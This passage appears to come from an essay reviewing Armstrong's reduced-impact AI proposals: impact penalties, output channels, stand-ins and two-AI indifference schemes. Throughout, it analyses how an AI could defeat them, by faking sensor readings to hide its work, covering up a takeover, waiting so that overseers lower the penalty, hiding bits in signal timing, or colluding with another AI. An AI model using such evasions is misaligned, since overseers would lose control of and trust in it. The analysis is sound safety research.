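Christiano replied by describing his arrangement in more detail. A quantum measurement decides whether any of the oracle's actions take effect. After 30 minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except one register, a small piece of memory that holds the answer. They read it after an hour, when the period covered by the penalty is over. The breakup happens after that period, so the oracle has no reason to prevent it.

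Yudkowsky asked whether this arrangement was anything more than an AI that cares only about the next hour, can output only a fixed number of bits, and gets blown up afterwards. If it was, he wanted a case in which the simpler design would fail. Christiano replied that an AI asked to maximise the chance of a reward signal within the hour might break out of the box and kill everyone to secure the signal, and that the penalty would discourage this. This answers the question well, but the arrangement is still modest. Christiano himself called it a formalisation of "stay in the box". He also doubted that anyone could define the hour, the box or the event X for an AI, and he knew of no way to stop it from choosing a harmful answer.

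He said he had persisted only to show that butterfly effects from things like moving electrons did not seem to be a problem. His argument on that point is convincing. Yudkowsky did not explicitly concede the point, but the breakup example no longer depends on chaos. Christiano protected the oracle from predictable effects only by ignoring everything after the first hour, whereas Armstrong wanted an AI that could be useful without ignoring the long-term future.

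Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky that the nanotechnology would be a danger if none of the measured features registered it and the penalty averaged the deviations. He proposed to base the penalty on the largest deviation instead and to choose features that small disturbances affect unpredictably but large ones affect predictably. The level of the Dow Jones share index, for example, might be a poor choice. If the company that built the AI were about to sell shares and publish the results of its first test, the AI could predict how its own success would move the index. It would foresee a large penalty and do nothing. The index's volatility might be harder to predict and so leave the AI free to act. Armstrong called the combination "a tall order" and worried mainly that there might not be enough such features to cover every kind of misbehaviour.

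Chaotic features have a drawback that Armstrong did not mention, which is that they may be fairly easy to fake even though they are hard to predict. Because the penalty compares forecasts, an AI that took over the world would not need to reproduce the exact volatility of the baseline, which it could not know. It could generate random figures with the usual spread.

### Subtracting forecasts and forecasting differences

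Armstrong's instruction to make the two forecasts first and subtract them afterwards greatly affects the result. To put invented figures on his hurricane example, suppose that a hurricane will hit exactly one of 100 coastal towns, and that the town it hits with the AI on is independent of the town it hits with the AI off. If the AI cannot predict which town will be hit, each has a 1% chance given X and a 1% chance given ¬X, so subtracting gives zero for every town. If the AI instead forecasts the difference between the two worlds, each town has a chance of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 of being hit in one world but not the other, which adds up to 1.98 over the 100 towns.

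The table compares three things the AI might do. The last row applies only if, once the storm had begun, the AI could discover where the storm would have gone.

| What the AI does | Subtracting forecasts, town unpredictable | Forecasting the difference, town unpredictable | Subtracting forecasts, town predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the weather alone | 0 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Steers the hurricane to a town it has chosen | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2 |
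| Steers the hurricane back to the town it would have hit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the AI forecasts the difference between the outcomes with it on and off, steering the hurricane anywhere brings no larger a penalty than leaving the weather alone, and steering it back to the town it would have hit with the AI off brings a smaller one, so the AI has a reason to control the weather. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes that reason, but only while the AI can't predict which town will be hit. If it can predict that the hurricane will hit one town with the AI on and another with it off, the figures in the last column apply and the incentive returns.

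An AI that kept revising its forecasts would move from the first column to the last as it watched the storm develop. The master AI of 2012 avoids this by forecasting only once, before it writes the disciple's code. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* suggested writing a fixed forecaster into the goal as another safeguard. The AI would then have no incentive to cancel chaotic effects that it could foresee but the forecaster could not. But the same gap would also let the AI nudge a storm towards a city without penalty, because the forecaster would treat the result as chance.

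### Offsetting, stasis and permissiveness

In *low impact*, Yudkowsky later separated several failures that the 2012 thread had treated as one. He assumed for the sake of argument that the distance between any two outcomes can be sensibly measured, and set the penalty at the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's plan and the outcome of doing nothing. He then imagined asking such an AI to cure cancer.

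The AI might cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged. This is an example of offsetting, where the AI acts to cancel the consequences of its own work. Offsetting can defeat the purpose of the task, which in this case was to reduce deaths. Similarly, an AI that had painted all the cars pink might interfere with people's eyesight so that they did not notice. An AI that had reduced the risk of a disaster from some other AI might release dangerous AIs at random to restore the earlier level of risk.

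Yudkowsky uses the term "stasis incentives" for a different failure, in which the AI takes control of things unrelated to its task to keep them as they would have been. It might edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course. While painting the cars, it might also use its paint to set up a weather-control system, so that nothing it did in its next task would disturb the weather.

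A chaotic system can also make an AI careless. If the AI will move every molecule in the atmosphere anyway, it loses nothing by moving them where it wants, perhaps to create a hurricane or a lightning strike on a chosen target. Yudkowsky calls this permissiveness. It is the opposite of stasis, but the middle column of the table contains incentives for both, because Yudkowsky's expected distance is also a forecast of the difference between outcomes.

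Armstrong's subtraction therefore deals with stasis and permissiveness as far as they result from unpredictable effects. It does much less to prevent offsetting, because the benefits of a task are usually predictable. Suppose that 60 million people would die next year without the AI, 10 million of them from cancer. With a cure, the forecast would be 50 million deaths. An AI that killed 10 million other people would make the two totals equal, whichever way it did the subtraction.

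Measuring more features would make such killing harder to hide, since murders change much more than the number of deaths. But it would also capture more of the cure's effects, including lower hospital incomes and a larger population. If the AI could not easily cancel all of these effects, it might leave cancer uncured.

Yudkowsky points out that the obvious remedy, exempting all consequences of completing the task, would also exempt harmful ones. If the pink paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread is a consequence of painting the cars. People want to exempt only the harmless consequences, but an AI would need knowledge of human values to identify them, and low impact was meant to avoid that requirement.

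He considers exempting only the typical consequences, those that most ways of completing the task would have. Nearly any way of painting cars pink will lead people to notice, but very few will consume the biosphere. His counterexample is that an AI shutting down a nuclear power plant should release as little radioactivity as possible rather than aim for the typical amount. As a fallback, he suggests that the AI could use an impact measure to list its plan's largest effects, so that its operators could decide which ones to allow.

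### Making a paperclip in secret

A simple example of the tendency to hide results came up in the comments on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. A reader called CCC noticed that one useful piece of information would survive the explosion: whether the AI had made its paperclip. A success might encourage more AI research and so change the future. The AI might therefore destroy the sensors in the surrounding cloud or make them give false readings, or it might wait until the last few seconds and hurriedly make one paperclip. CCC thought this fairly innocuous for an AI failure.

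Another commenter based the example of the "cover-up" AI, which takes over the universe to hide its paperclip, on a more general argument. People build an AI because they want its product, and they will act differently if they get it. Anything worth making will therefore have a large impact unless the AI prevents people from learning about it.

Armstrong replied that the AI could not hide a takeover from its own forecasts. Another participant added that the penalty for a takeover, secret or open, should still be far higher than the penalty for one paperclip. This is probably right in this experiment, because Armstrong had specified that nobody watches the AI and that people are very unlikely to detect the paperclip. Armstrong acknowledged that the same assumption makes the paperclip useless, and he left the problem of getting useful work out of the AI for later. His reply therefore rules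 out a cover-up only when the AI has almost no effects to hide.

A comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact* had raised the same difficulty about the AI itself. A new, advanced AI might realise that its greatest effect would come from people learning that it existed, and try to minimise that effect. Doing nothing would not be enough if people already knew about it. In terms of the earlier inequality, R₀ would be large, and the AI might accept a drastic plan that made people forget.

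### How far the paper answers the objection

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example of chaos, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The result matters a great deal, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count the breakfast as high impact, since many trivial things could have swung such a close election. They therefore count only changes that the AI could have predicted. If it gives Alice a 50% chance of winning with or without its breakfast, it receives no penalty for her victory.

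This is essentially Christiano's first reply. The example works because the voter is unpredictable. An AI that understood the voter well enough might foresee that Bob would win without it and that Alice would win if it served apricots. The same breakfast would then have the largest possible effect on the forecast of the election. The AI could harmlessly avoid the penalty by serving biscuits, but if it had only apricots, it would have a reason to tamper with the vote count.

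In *low impact*, Yudkowsky worries that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the AI's knowledge with the world. He asks whether an AI could release poisons into the environment as long as it did not know who would be hurt. A penalty that includes the total number of deaths would cover this case if the AI could predict that a thousand more people would die, even without knowing who they would be. The worry is more serious for harms that the AI cannot foresee even in total, because it has no reason to avoid them.

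Armstrong and Levinstein come closest to addressing the rest of Yudkowsky's objection in a footnote about an AI that takes control of the world and resets the measured variables. They treat this as something a powerful AI could do, but do not consider that the penalty might motivate the AI to do it. Their formula compares only the forecasts given X and given ¬X, so even a drastic action lowers R if it brings the two back together. Their closing list of known issues includes unforeseen loopholes, self-modification and the combined effect of many AIs, but not offsetting. Later researchers designed baselines specifically to prevent offsetting.

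The omission matters most where Armstrong and Levinstein consider what happens if people notice the AI's work. They point out that news of it might spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole development of AI. They conclude that there may be no safe value of μ, because the AI would have to either do nothing or have a large impact. They do not discuss whether the AI would try to stop the news from spreading.

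## Getting useful work from one low-impact AI

People build an AI because they want it to change something. Naiff and Goel take their model task from Yudkowsky. An AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The task needs technology far beyond ours, so the instruction to do nothing else has to work on a very powerful system. But anyone who saw the plate would know that such a system existed. Biologists would study the strawberries, and governments and companies would hurry to build their own AIs, so the AI would change the world even if it did only what it was told.

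Nobody can list in advance all the harm an AI might do, but people who set a task usually know what good they want from it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore explore exempting that benefit alone from the penalty, but first they consider making the penalty smaller.

### Lowering the penalty weight

The designers could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Suppose the AI can do nothing, carry out the task modestly with value u₁ and penalty R₁, or take over with a higher value u₂ and a higher penalty R₂. It prefers the modest plan to doing nothing if μ is below u₁/R₁, and to a takeover if μ is above (u₂ − u₁)/(R₂ − R₁). Some values of μ satisfy both conditions only if

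u₁/R₁ > u₂/R₂

In other words, the modest plan has to achieve more per unit of impact than the takeover does.

As in the earlier paperclip example, the table gives making one paperclip a value of 0.95 and a takeover a value of 0.9999 and a penalty of 50. Only the penalty for making the paperclip varies, and it rises as more people notice the paperclip and react to it.

| Penalty for making the paperclip | AI does nothing | AI makes the paperclip and stops | AI takes over |
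|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | μ above 47.5 | μ from 0.0010 to 47.5 | μ below 0.0010 |
| 5 | μ above 0.19 | μ from 0.0011 to 0.19 | μ below 0.0011 |
| 40 | μ above 0.024 | μ from 0.0050 to 0.024 | μ below 0.0050 |
| 47 | μ above 0.020 | μ from 0.017 to 0.020 | μ below 0.017 |
| 48 | μ above 0.020 | never | μ below 0.020 |

The safe range disappears when the paperclip's penalty reaches about 47.5, which is still less than the penalty for a takeover. Beyond that point, lowering μ makes the AI go directly from doing nothing to taking over.

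Even where a safe range exists, the designers can miss it. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designers might spend a million steps lowering μ while the AI does nothing, and that the next step might make it dangerous. In the second row, for example, designers who started at a million and subtracted 1 each time would reach μ = 1 with an AI that had never acted. Their next step would remove the penalty. Halving μ each time would be safer and would find the safe range in the first three rows, but it could skip the narrow range in the fourth. While the AI does nothing, the designers can't tell which row applies.

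In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, TurnTrout (2020), the forum name of the researcher Alex Turner, worked out when a gradual search is safe. Suppose the goal's value lies between 0 and 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable one, and the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than the worst. The AI will then adopt a reasonable plan at some μ at least three times as high as any at which it would adopt a catastrophic one. Designers who always lower μ by less than a factor of three therefore cannot skip the safe range. They also need a safe starting value, and TurnTrout suggests setting 1/μ to the impact of making one paperclip, which makes the penalty for a paperclip as large as the goal's maximum value.

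This gives designers something definite to estimate, but they can't count on a tenfold gap if people will notice the AI's work. A commenter suggested a fixed limit on impact instead of a weight. In the last row of the table, a limit between 48 and 50 would get the paperclip made, though the designers would have to set it very precisely. TurnTrout prefers a weight because it tends to leave more room before the first catastrophe. In the first row, the top of the safe range for μ is about 48,000 times the bottom, compared with 2,500 times for a limit.

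Choosing the weight is still a problem for penalties of this kind. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the weight after each observed violation and lower it after safe actions. This keeps the long-run rate of violations near a chosen target but offers little protection if the first violation is a takeover.

Lowering μ whenever the AI does nothing may also give it a reason to wait. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The AI could keep refusing until the terms suited it. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong had already mentioned that an AI could deliberately do nothing to get people to set the penalty too low.

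Even a working penalty may not prevent this, because people outside the room can't tell a silent AI from one whose switch-on signal failed. If they respond to both by lowering μ and trying again, the successor's takeover appears in both forecasts. The AI then incurs no penalty for waiting, even with μ at 1, when it should otherwise count the takeover as an enormous effect of its own silence. In the first row of the table, it would expect 0.9999 from waiting and 0.93 from making the paperclip itself. Armstrong replied to the commenter that his barrier against acausal trade, or some variant of it, could prevent this kind of thing, but he did not explain how. The barrier subtracts what the goal would achieve if the AI were never switched on. If that amount is the same whether the AI waits or acts, waiting still scores higher.

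### Exempting the message

In Armstrong's 2013 story, a comet threatens the Earth. The world's governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim the laser. They ask for the coordinates from a superintelligent AI whose crude goal is to save all humans. Armstrong wanted the AI to provide the coordinates, switch itself off and do nothing else. An ordinary impact penalty would deter it from answering, because its answer determines whether the Earth stays habitable.

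To let the AI answer through the output channel, Armstrong added its message, O, to the conditions in the likelihood-ratio penalty. With S for the slice of the future and B for the background knowledge from before the switch-on, Bayes' rule separates the evidence into parts:

P(X|S,O,B) / P(¬X|S,O,B) = [P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,O,B)] × [P(O|X,B) / P(O|¬X,B)] × [P(X|B) / P(¬X|B)]

The left side gives the odds that the AI ran, for an examiner who has seen both the message and the slice. The middle ratio on the right is the evidence from the message itself, which may be overwhelming. Armstrong penalises only the first ratio, which is the evidence the slice adds once the examiner knows the message.

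Suppose the Earth has a 99% chance of surviving if the laser receives the right coordinates. Both forecasts now assume that it receives them, so survival is equally likely in both and brings no penalty. If the AI also releases self-replicating probes, they appear only in the forecast given X, because the right coordinates alone would not produce them. The penalty is then very large.

The exemption can also cover the news that the AI worked. People who receive good coordinates will credit the AI whether or not it ran, because they cannot see into its room, so they react the same way in both forecasts. The penalty for helping therefore falls back towards its minimum, and there may again be a safe range for μ. A commenter asked what would happen if people needed a second AI within 50 years. Armstrong answered that if they would run it only because the first had worked, they must learn of that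 success through the channel alone. He also considered exempting what people saw of the AI by adding a camera feed, or even the signals in an observer's optic nerve, to the channel, though he warned that filming the AI was not safe.

The comparison requires that the same message could arrive with the AI off. Otherwise O and ¬X could never occur together, and P(S|¬X,O,B) would be undefined. Armstrong's design therefore connects the output wire to an excited, noisy gas that produces a random message if the AI never starts. The gas will almost never produce useful coordinates, but the probability only has to be above zero.

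Daniel Dewey objected that the gas might not be the most likely source of such a message. As an example with invented figures, suppose the coordinates take 64 bits, so the gas types them with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Suppose also that, after the signal fails, something else, such as a cosmic ray, has a one-in-a-trillion chance of switching the AI on, and that the AI then sends the right coordinates. Given ¬X and O, the odds are about 18 million to 1 that the AI was running. The baseline would then contain the AI it was supposed to leave out, so a takeover could appear in both forecasts without being penalized.

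Armstrong's corrected penalty is

R = E′[ P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B) ]

Õ has the same content as O but specifies that the gas produced it. This rules out the cosmic ray, but not stranger explanations, such as aliens who control the gas. The commenter who raised these explanations suggested making messages so short that the gas could plausibly have typed them by chance. The designers could split a question that needs an n-bit answer into n one-bit questions, and the gas would type any given bit half the time. Another participant had pointed out that separate AIs answering parts of a question might collude to assemble a long message.

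Armstrong and Levinstein extend the output channel to their other measures. For the twenty billion questions, for example, the penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X,O) − P(V_w|¬X,O)|

Armstrong and Levinstein keep the random sender but write O on both sides, without the tilde. Taken literally, their formulas have the fault that Dewey found in 2013.

### What a message can still do

Armstrong described the 2013 design as a "no back channels for action" AI more than a truly reduced-impact one. It blocks every way for the AI to affect the world except its message, which remains as dangerous as before. For example, if the AI could send free text, it might send plans for a machine that would take over the world. In the baseline, the gas types the same plans, people build the same machine, and the world ends up in the same state. The ratio is 1, so no value of μ would discourage the AI from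 sending them.

The designers can limit what the wire carries, but even coordinates could still allow some harm. One commenter suggested that the AI might destroy only part of the comet and divert the rest onto a city. Armstrong did not see what an AI with the goal of saving humans would gain by that. Someone else replied that they had met people who could argue lucidly that destroying a city would benefit humanity as a whole, for instance by making later extinction less likely. Another reader worried that the AI could hide extra information in the timing of the electrical pulses, and wanted the channel to have no more capacity than the answer needed.

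The most restrictive suggestion was to allow a single yes or no, perhaps on whether to approve a plan for space exploration. Its proposer recognised that each use would give the AI one more bit of influence, and he did not know how few bits it would need to escape. He thought it might help to ask only questions with a single correct answer that is hard to find but easy to check, which would leave little room for a hidden message. Armstrong mentioned applying a reduced penalty to effects that pass through parts of the channel. This would discourage the largest of these effects, but it would also bring back the problem of choosing a weight.

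### A stand-in and a lucky success

In July 2015, in *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong proposed a way to get useful advice without exempting the message. The AI would share its box with a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. If the AI does not send a message, the emulation sends one, so a sensible message is no longer strong evidence that the AI ran. If emulations aren't available, he suggested using a human volunteer willing to die or take amnesia pills afterwards.

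With only this change, the AI's safest course is to imitate the stand-in perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the stand-in. Armstrong therefore conditioned the penalty on success. In his example, people ask for investment advice that will earn them ten million dollars within a year. The stand-in, an emulation running fast enough to experience three weeks, might have a 0.1% chance of providing it, while the AI could be almost certain to. If the penalty compares only futures in which the advice worked, the AI is not penalized for making people rich, but it is penalized for any other difference from the futures in which the emulation happened to succeed.

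By September Armstrong had decided that the emulation was unnecessary. In his post on chatbots, he replaced it with either a chatbot trained on financial news, so that the AI would act as the "luckiest chatbot", or a program that picks at random from fixed answers. Christiano suggested having an evaluator compare the AI's message with a real person's in a small share of runs, and then having the operators shred both messages. That would avoid hiding anyone in a box and work for open-ended questions, but an AI that only had to pass for human would have no reason to give better advice than a human.

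Armstrong and Levinstein define success by an announcement, A. If the advice makes them ten times richer, they will announce a year later that it was good. An announcement is easier to define than wealth, but it would be a dangerous goal because an AI told to bring about A could forge it. They argue that A is safe as a condition because, without the AI, people would normally make the announcement only if they had become rich. Forging it would incur a penalty because the resulting world would differ from one where people had become rich without the AI.

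Their clearest example has a thousand stocks. The AI names one if it is on, and a random selector names one if it is off. A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others, so

P(A|¬X) = 1/1000

If the AI can identify the winner 90% of the time, it makes A 900 times as likely. It would be penalised for sabotaging the other companies, because an ordinary lucky guess doesn't involve sabotage. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of something that people might have achieved without it.

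| | 2013 post | The paper's output channel | The paper's stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender when the AI is off | Noisy gas | A system that produces random messages | A person, an emulation, a chatbot or a random selector |
| Added to the condition | O with the AI on, Õ with it off | O in both cases | A in both cases |
| What escapes the penalty | All effects of the message | All effects of the message | Success, and whatever usually comes with it |

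The only idea in the table that is new since 2013 is the use of a stand-in together with success, which Armstrong had already published on the forum in July 2015. The paper adds the announcement, whereas the posts condition on the investment result itself.

Armstrong and Levinstein do not discuss a difficulty with the stock example. Suppose one stock has a 5% chance of winning and the AI, which knows no more than its two forecasts assume, always names it. The chance of A rises from 0.1% to 5%. But that stock wins in every successful future with the AI, and in only 5% of successful futures with the random selector. A penalty that depends on which stock won would therefore push the AI back towards choosing at random. The designers could solve this by conditioning on the AI's choice as well as on A, which should be safe when the AI can only send one of a thousand stock names.

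The penalty would also have to cover futures without the announcement. Armstrong and Levinstein require the AI to have low impact only given the announcement. If its goal were wealth itself, it might enrich its owners by taking over and then stop them from announcing anything. A second comparison, between futures with the AI and futures without it, all with no announcement, would cover that case.

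### How rare the success can be

The argument for safety depends on P(A|¬X) not being too low. If an ordinary lucky guess is very unlikely, most announcements in the baseline may have a stranger cause. In the table, whose figures are invented, the chance of a false announcement through fraud or error is 1 in 100,000 for every task.

| Chance that the stand-in succeeds | Share of baseline announcements that are false |
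|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |

In the last row, the baseline given A is mostly a world of fraud and error, so a world where the AI forged the announcement would differ little from it. Armstrong suggested in *The AI, the best human advisor* that the chance of success should be above about 1 in 10,000, because odd events begin to matter below that. His limit is reasonable on these figures, but the right limit depends on how often odd events happen.

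Rare successes can also be more dangerous even when they are genuine. If D is some disaster, then

P(D|A,¬X) ≤ P(D|¬X) / P(A|¬X)

If the stand-in's advice has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a market crash and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance of a crash among its successes could be as high as 1 in 10,000. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. An AI that made its own successes resemble the stand-in's would take on the same risk. A commenter on the July post noticed that allowing less probable results improves the advice but also increases the danger of a crash or a civil war from which the users happen to profit. Armstrong also wanted a goal of moderate size, since a goal with a large impact gives the AI more room to hide other effects.

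The same arithmetic applies to quantilization, a method that ranks examples of human behaviour by score and imitates a random one from the top fraction q. No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the examples. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. It did better than a score-maximising agent on all three, but it clearly beat plain imitation on only one, where a robot had to hop forward and q was 1%. A low-impact AI has a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer, because its bound holds only to the extent that the penalty keeps its successes similar to the stand-in's.

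Another reader of the July post asked why anyone should trust a human stand-in, since people can be dangerous too. Armstrong answered that an emulation with three weeks to think was unlikely to write a single message that would start a takeover of the universe, and agreed that it should not have much longer. A random choice among stocks is easier to trust, but random choice can succeed only at tasks with a short list of possible answers, which rules out aiming at the comet. If the right coordinates covered a billionth of the sky, random aiming would fall far below Armstrong's limit. Human astronomers would be poor stand-ins because they lack the data. Armstrong divided the coordinates between two AIs so that the laser could be aimed without trusting either one with the whole message.

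## Getting a large result from two AIs that each assume the other is off

Armstrong was not satisfied with the output channel either, and wrote in April 2015 that exempting it felt like cheating. Several AIs that each have little impact can have a large impact together. This was a known danger, and that month he proposed a design that makes use of it.

In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. As in the comet story, a laser needs coordinates that a single low-impact AI would not supply, so the designers ask one AI, Alice, for the x-coordinate and another, Bob, for the y-coordinate. Event X switches on Alice, and event Y switches on Bob.

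1. Alice's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate. It evaluates both this goal and its impact penalty on the assumption ¬Y, that Bob has failed.
2. If Bob has failed, the laser lacks a correct y-coordinate and will miss. The asteroid will strike whatever Alice does, so giving the right answer has almost no impact, and Alice gives it.
3. Bob assumes ¬X and outputs the correct y-coordinate for the same reason.
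4. In fact both AIs are almost certain to be on. The laser receives both coordinates and destroys the asteroid.

Suppose the laser uses a random number for any missing coordinate, and that a random number is right one time in 1,000 (an invented figure).

| AIs that work | Chance that the laser hits |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Alice only | 1 in 1,000 |
| Bob only | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both | Certain |

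Alice compares the second row with the first, so it calculates that it changes the chance of a hit by about 0.001. Bob compares the third row with the first. Neither AI's penalty depends on the last row. Armstrong's 2013 likelihood-ratio penalty would be stricter, because a hit is 1,000 times as likely with Alice as without. The average ratio would rise from 1, its minimum, to about 2. More precise coordinates would not reduce the average, because a lucky hit would be rarer but stronger evidence.

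Bob's "failure" meant in the April version that something had scrambled its output, while in the paper it means that Bob never turned on. The April version lets Alice see Bob at work without doubting the assumption, but anything Bob did by another route, such as escaping, would be part of Alice's baseline. The paper's version removes Bob from the baseline completely, but Alice must never find out that Bob is on.

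### Acting on an assumption without believing it

Some readers objected to lying to the AIs. Armstrong referred them to his post *Utility vs Probability*, which shows that designers can get the effect of a false belief by changing an AI's utility function. Doubling the odds of an event has the same effect on an AI's choices as doubling how much its options differ in value when the event happens. To make Alice act as if Bob were certainly off, the designers leave its utility U unchanged if Bob is off and replace it with a constant c if Bob is on. The expected value of the new utility, U′, is

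E(U′) = P(¬Y) E(U|¬Y) + P(Y) c

If Alice cannot affect whether Bob is on, the last term is the same for every action, and P(¬Y) multiplies every action's value by the same amount. Alice then ranks its options exactly as it would if it were sure that Bob was off, even though it knows that Bob is probably on. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves this for agents that maximise a reward. It compares an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, since losing the bet would not reduce the second agent's reward.

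In the paper, each AI may be "indifferent or nearly indifferent" to what happens if the other is on. Near-indifference is not always enough, because the indifference has to be closer to perfect when failures are rarer. Suppose Bob fails once in a million times, and Alice still gives worlds with Bob on a thousandth of their normal weight. Those worlds would then count about a thousand times as much in Alice's decision as the worlds where Bob is off, so Alice would treat saving the Earth as an enormous impact.

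One commenter asked why Armstrong needed two AIs, arguing that splitting the coordinates between them was unnecessary if designers could make an AI act on any assumption they liked, and wouldn't fool the AI if they couldn't. Armstrong answered that "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact" is hard to define, whereas reduced impact is easier and a false belief much easier, so he wanted to combine the two easier ones.

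That does not quite explain why a second AI is needed, since a single AI could give both coordinates while assuming that nobody would receive them. Armstrong later used a similar assumption by itself. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) he describes a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded only on the rare occasions when the operators do not see its answer and an automatic system scores it instead. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers. But an impact penalty calculated on the assumption that nobody reads a message cannot discourage harmful content. Alice assumes that its own message arrives and only Bob's is missing, so if Alice hid something dangerous in the x-coordinate, the penalty would count it.

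This is the main advantage over an output channel, where everything the message does is exempt from the penalty. But Armstrong and Levinstein go too far when they write that the design can still preclude all negative impacts, because neither AI's penalty includes harm that requires both messages. The AIs have little room to cause such harm, since they send only two numbers between them and each number has a right answer.

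### Splitting a yes or no

The asteroid problem is easy to divide because half the coordinates are useless without the other half. A commenter called jimrandomh pointed out that most problems do not come with such a division. He added that a yes-or-no question seems impossible to divide, but then found a way to do it.

Let Q be the question that matters. The designers choose a second, inconsequential yes-or-no question, H, which both AIs can answer reliably but people cannot, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The first AI combines its answers to Q and H with "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives yes if exactly one of them is yes. The second AI answers only H. Each assumes that the other will output the result of a coin toss. The operators then combine the two outputs with XOR.

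| Q | H | First AI's output (Q XOR H) | Second AI's output (H) | The two outputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column always matches the first. Neither output alone reveals anything about Q, since each is yes in one of the two rows where Q is no and one of the two where Q is yes. Cryptographers hide messages the same way, by combining them with random bits. Both AIs get the same bit from the hard question without having to communicate.

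The method works only if nobody else can answer H. If people could guess it correctly 90% of the time, they could work out the answer to Q from the first AI's output with 90% reliability, and that AI would have to count the consequences as its own impact. The same would happen if somebody answered H later.

Designers could use several hard questions to obtain a longer answer, one bit at a time, but they would lose the protection of splitting the coordinates. The first AI assumes that nobody can decipher its output, so the penalty would not deter it from encoding plans for a dangerous machine. Armstrong called the extension an "interesting generalisation" and said the next step was to allow the AIs more interaction with the world.

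### A world that is about to end

Alice plans for a world in which the laser misses and the asteroid strikes, so it has little reason to care what happens afterwards. One commenter imagined Alice starting a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and keeping its impact low by recruiting only people who would not want their money back before the strike.

How serious this is depends on when the penalty compares the worlds. If it compares them only at a single time, 50 years after the switch-on, and the asteroid is due next year, the strike will have erased most of what Alice did on Earth. Comparing them at every moment before the strike would detect the scheme much better. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong made the asteroid less than certain to hit. He had another reason for this, but it would also help here because Alice would have to consider futures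 in which the Earth survived.

Another reader suggested that an AI that could not trust the information people gave it might kill everyone so that nobody could trick it into having a large impact. If the indifference worked, Alice would not have this reason to kill people, because the trick succeeds only when both AIs are on, and Alice has no preference about what happens in that case.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the example in a comment under Armstrong's link to the paper. She argued that if the designers have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe oracle that does only mathematics and use it to solve the problem. If they expect the AI to work out the physics for itself, even "correct x coordinate" may be a dangerous goal, since the AI might achieve it by influencing the world in a way nobody intended. Another participant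 in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* replied that the asteroid only illustrated how two uncoordinated AIs could minimise their impact. That is a fair answer to Kosoy's first point, but her second applies to any task the designers cannot model, and they would most want a powerful AI for those tasks.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the design fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, because Alice has to act as if Bob were off while watching Bob move around. Changing Alice's utility function instead of its belief does not solve this. Alice may then know that Bob is on, but its choices depend only on worlds in which Bob is off and something else looks exactly like Bob. It will act on the least unlikely of these far-fetched explanations, and Armstrong and Levinstein call the resulting behaviour "undefined".

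### From the assumed case to the real one

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider having each AI write the program for a robot that would go out and aim the laser. Bob, assuming that Alice is off, would work out general rules such as "don't take over the world" and build them into its robot. The designers would hope that Bob's robot followed these rules when it met Alice's robot.

The robot might carry "low impact" over to its real situation. If Alice is on, giving the correct y-coordinate has a large impact, so the robot would refuse to aim. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest avoiding this with rules that do not depend on whether Alice is on, or by conditioning the comparison on a successful deflection. They consider another problem harder. Bob might give its robot the rule "if ¬X, nothing happens, if X, a nuclear war starts". Bob's penalty covers only the case ¬X, so Bob would count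 this rule as having no impact.

Armstrong had noticed this flaw in April. His first remedy was a test in which a hypothetical superintelligence would read the AI's output and try to deduce that the other AI's state mattered to it. If the robot's program did not refer to that state, even implicitly, the robot should behave the same way whether the other AI was on or off. But it was hard to define what counts as an implicit reference.

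Armstrong restated the problem without lasers in *Help needed* (2015). In his example, the US president may die of natural causes on 1 April next year. The designers have an AI that will behave "nicely" if the president dies, but they have no definition of niceness and do not know how the AI will behave if the president lives. Armstrong asked whether they could extend the good behaviour to the second case. He added that the vice-president is a warmonger who would start a nuclear war on taking office, so launching a coup on 2 April would be nice if the president dies but disastrous if the president lives.

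A commenter thought the question was badly posed because, without a definition of niceness, nobody could tell whether an answer had extended it. Armstrong believed he could extend the behaviour without knowing what it was. In *The president didn't die*, he listed six failed attempts.

| What the designers try | Why it fails |
|---|---|
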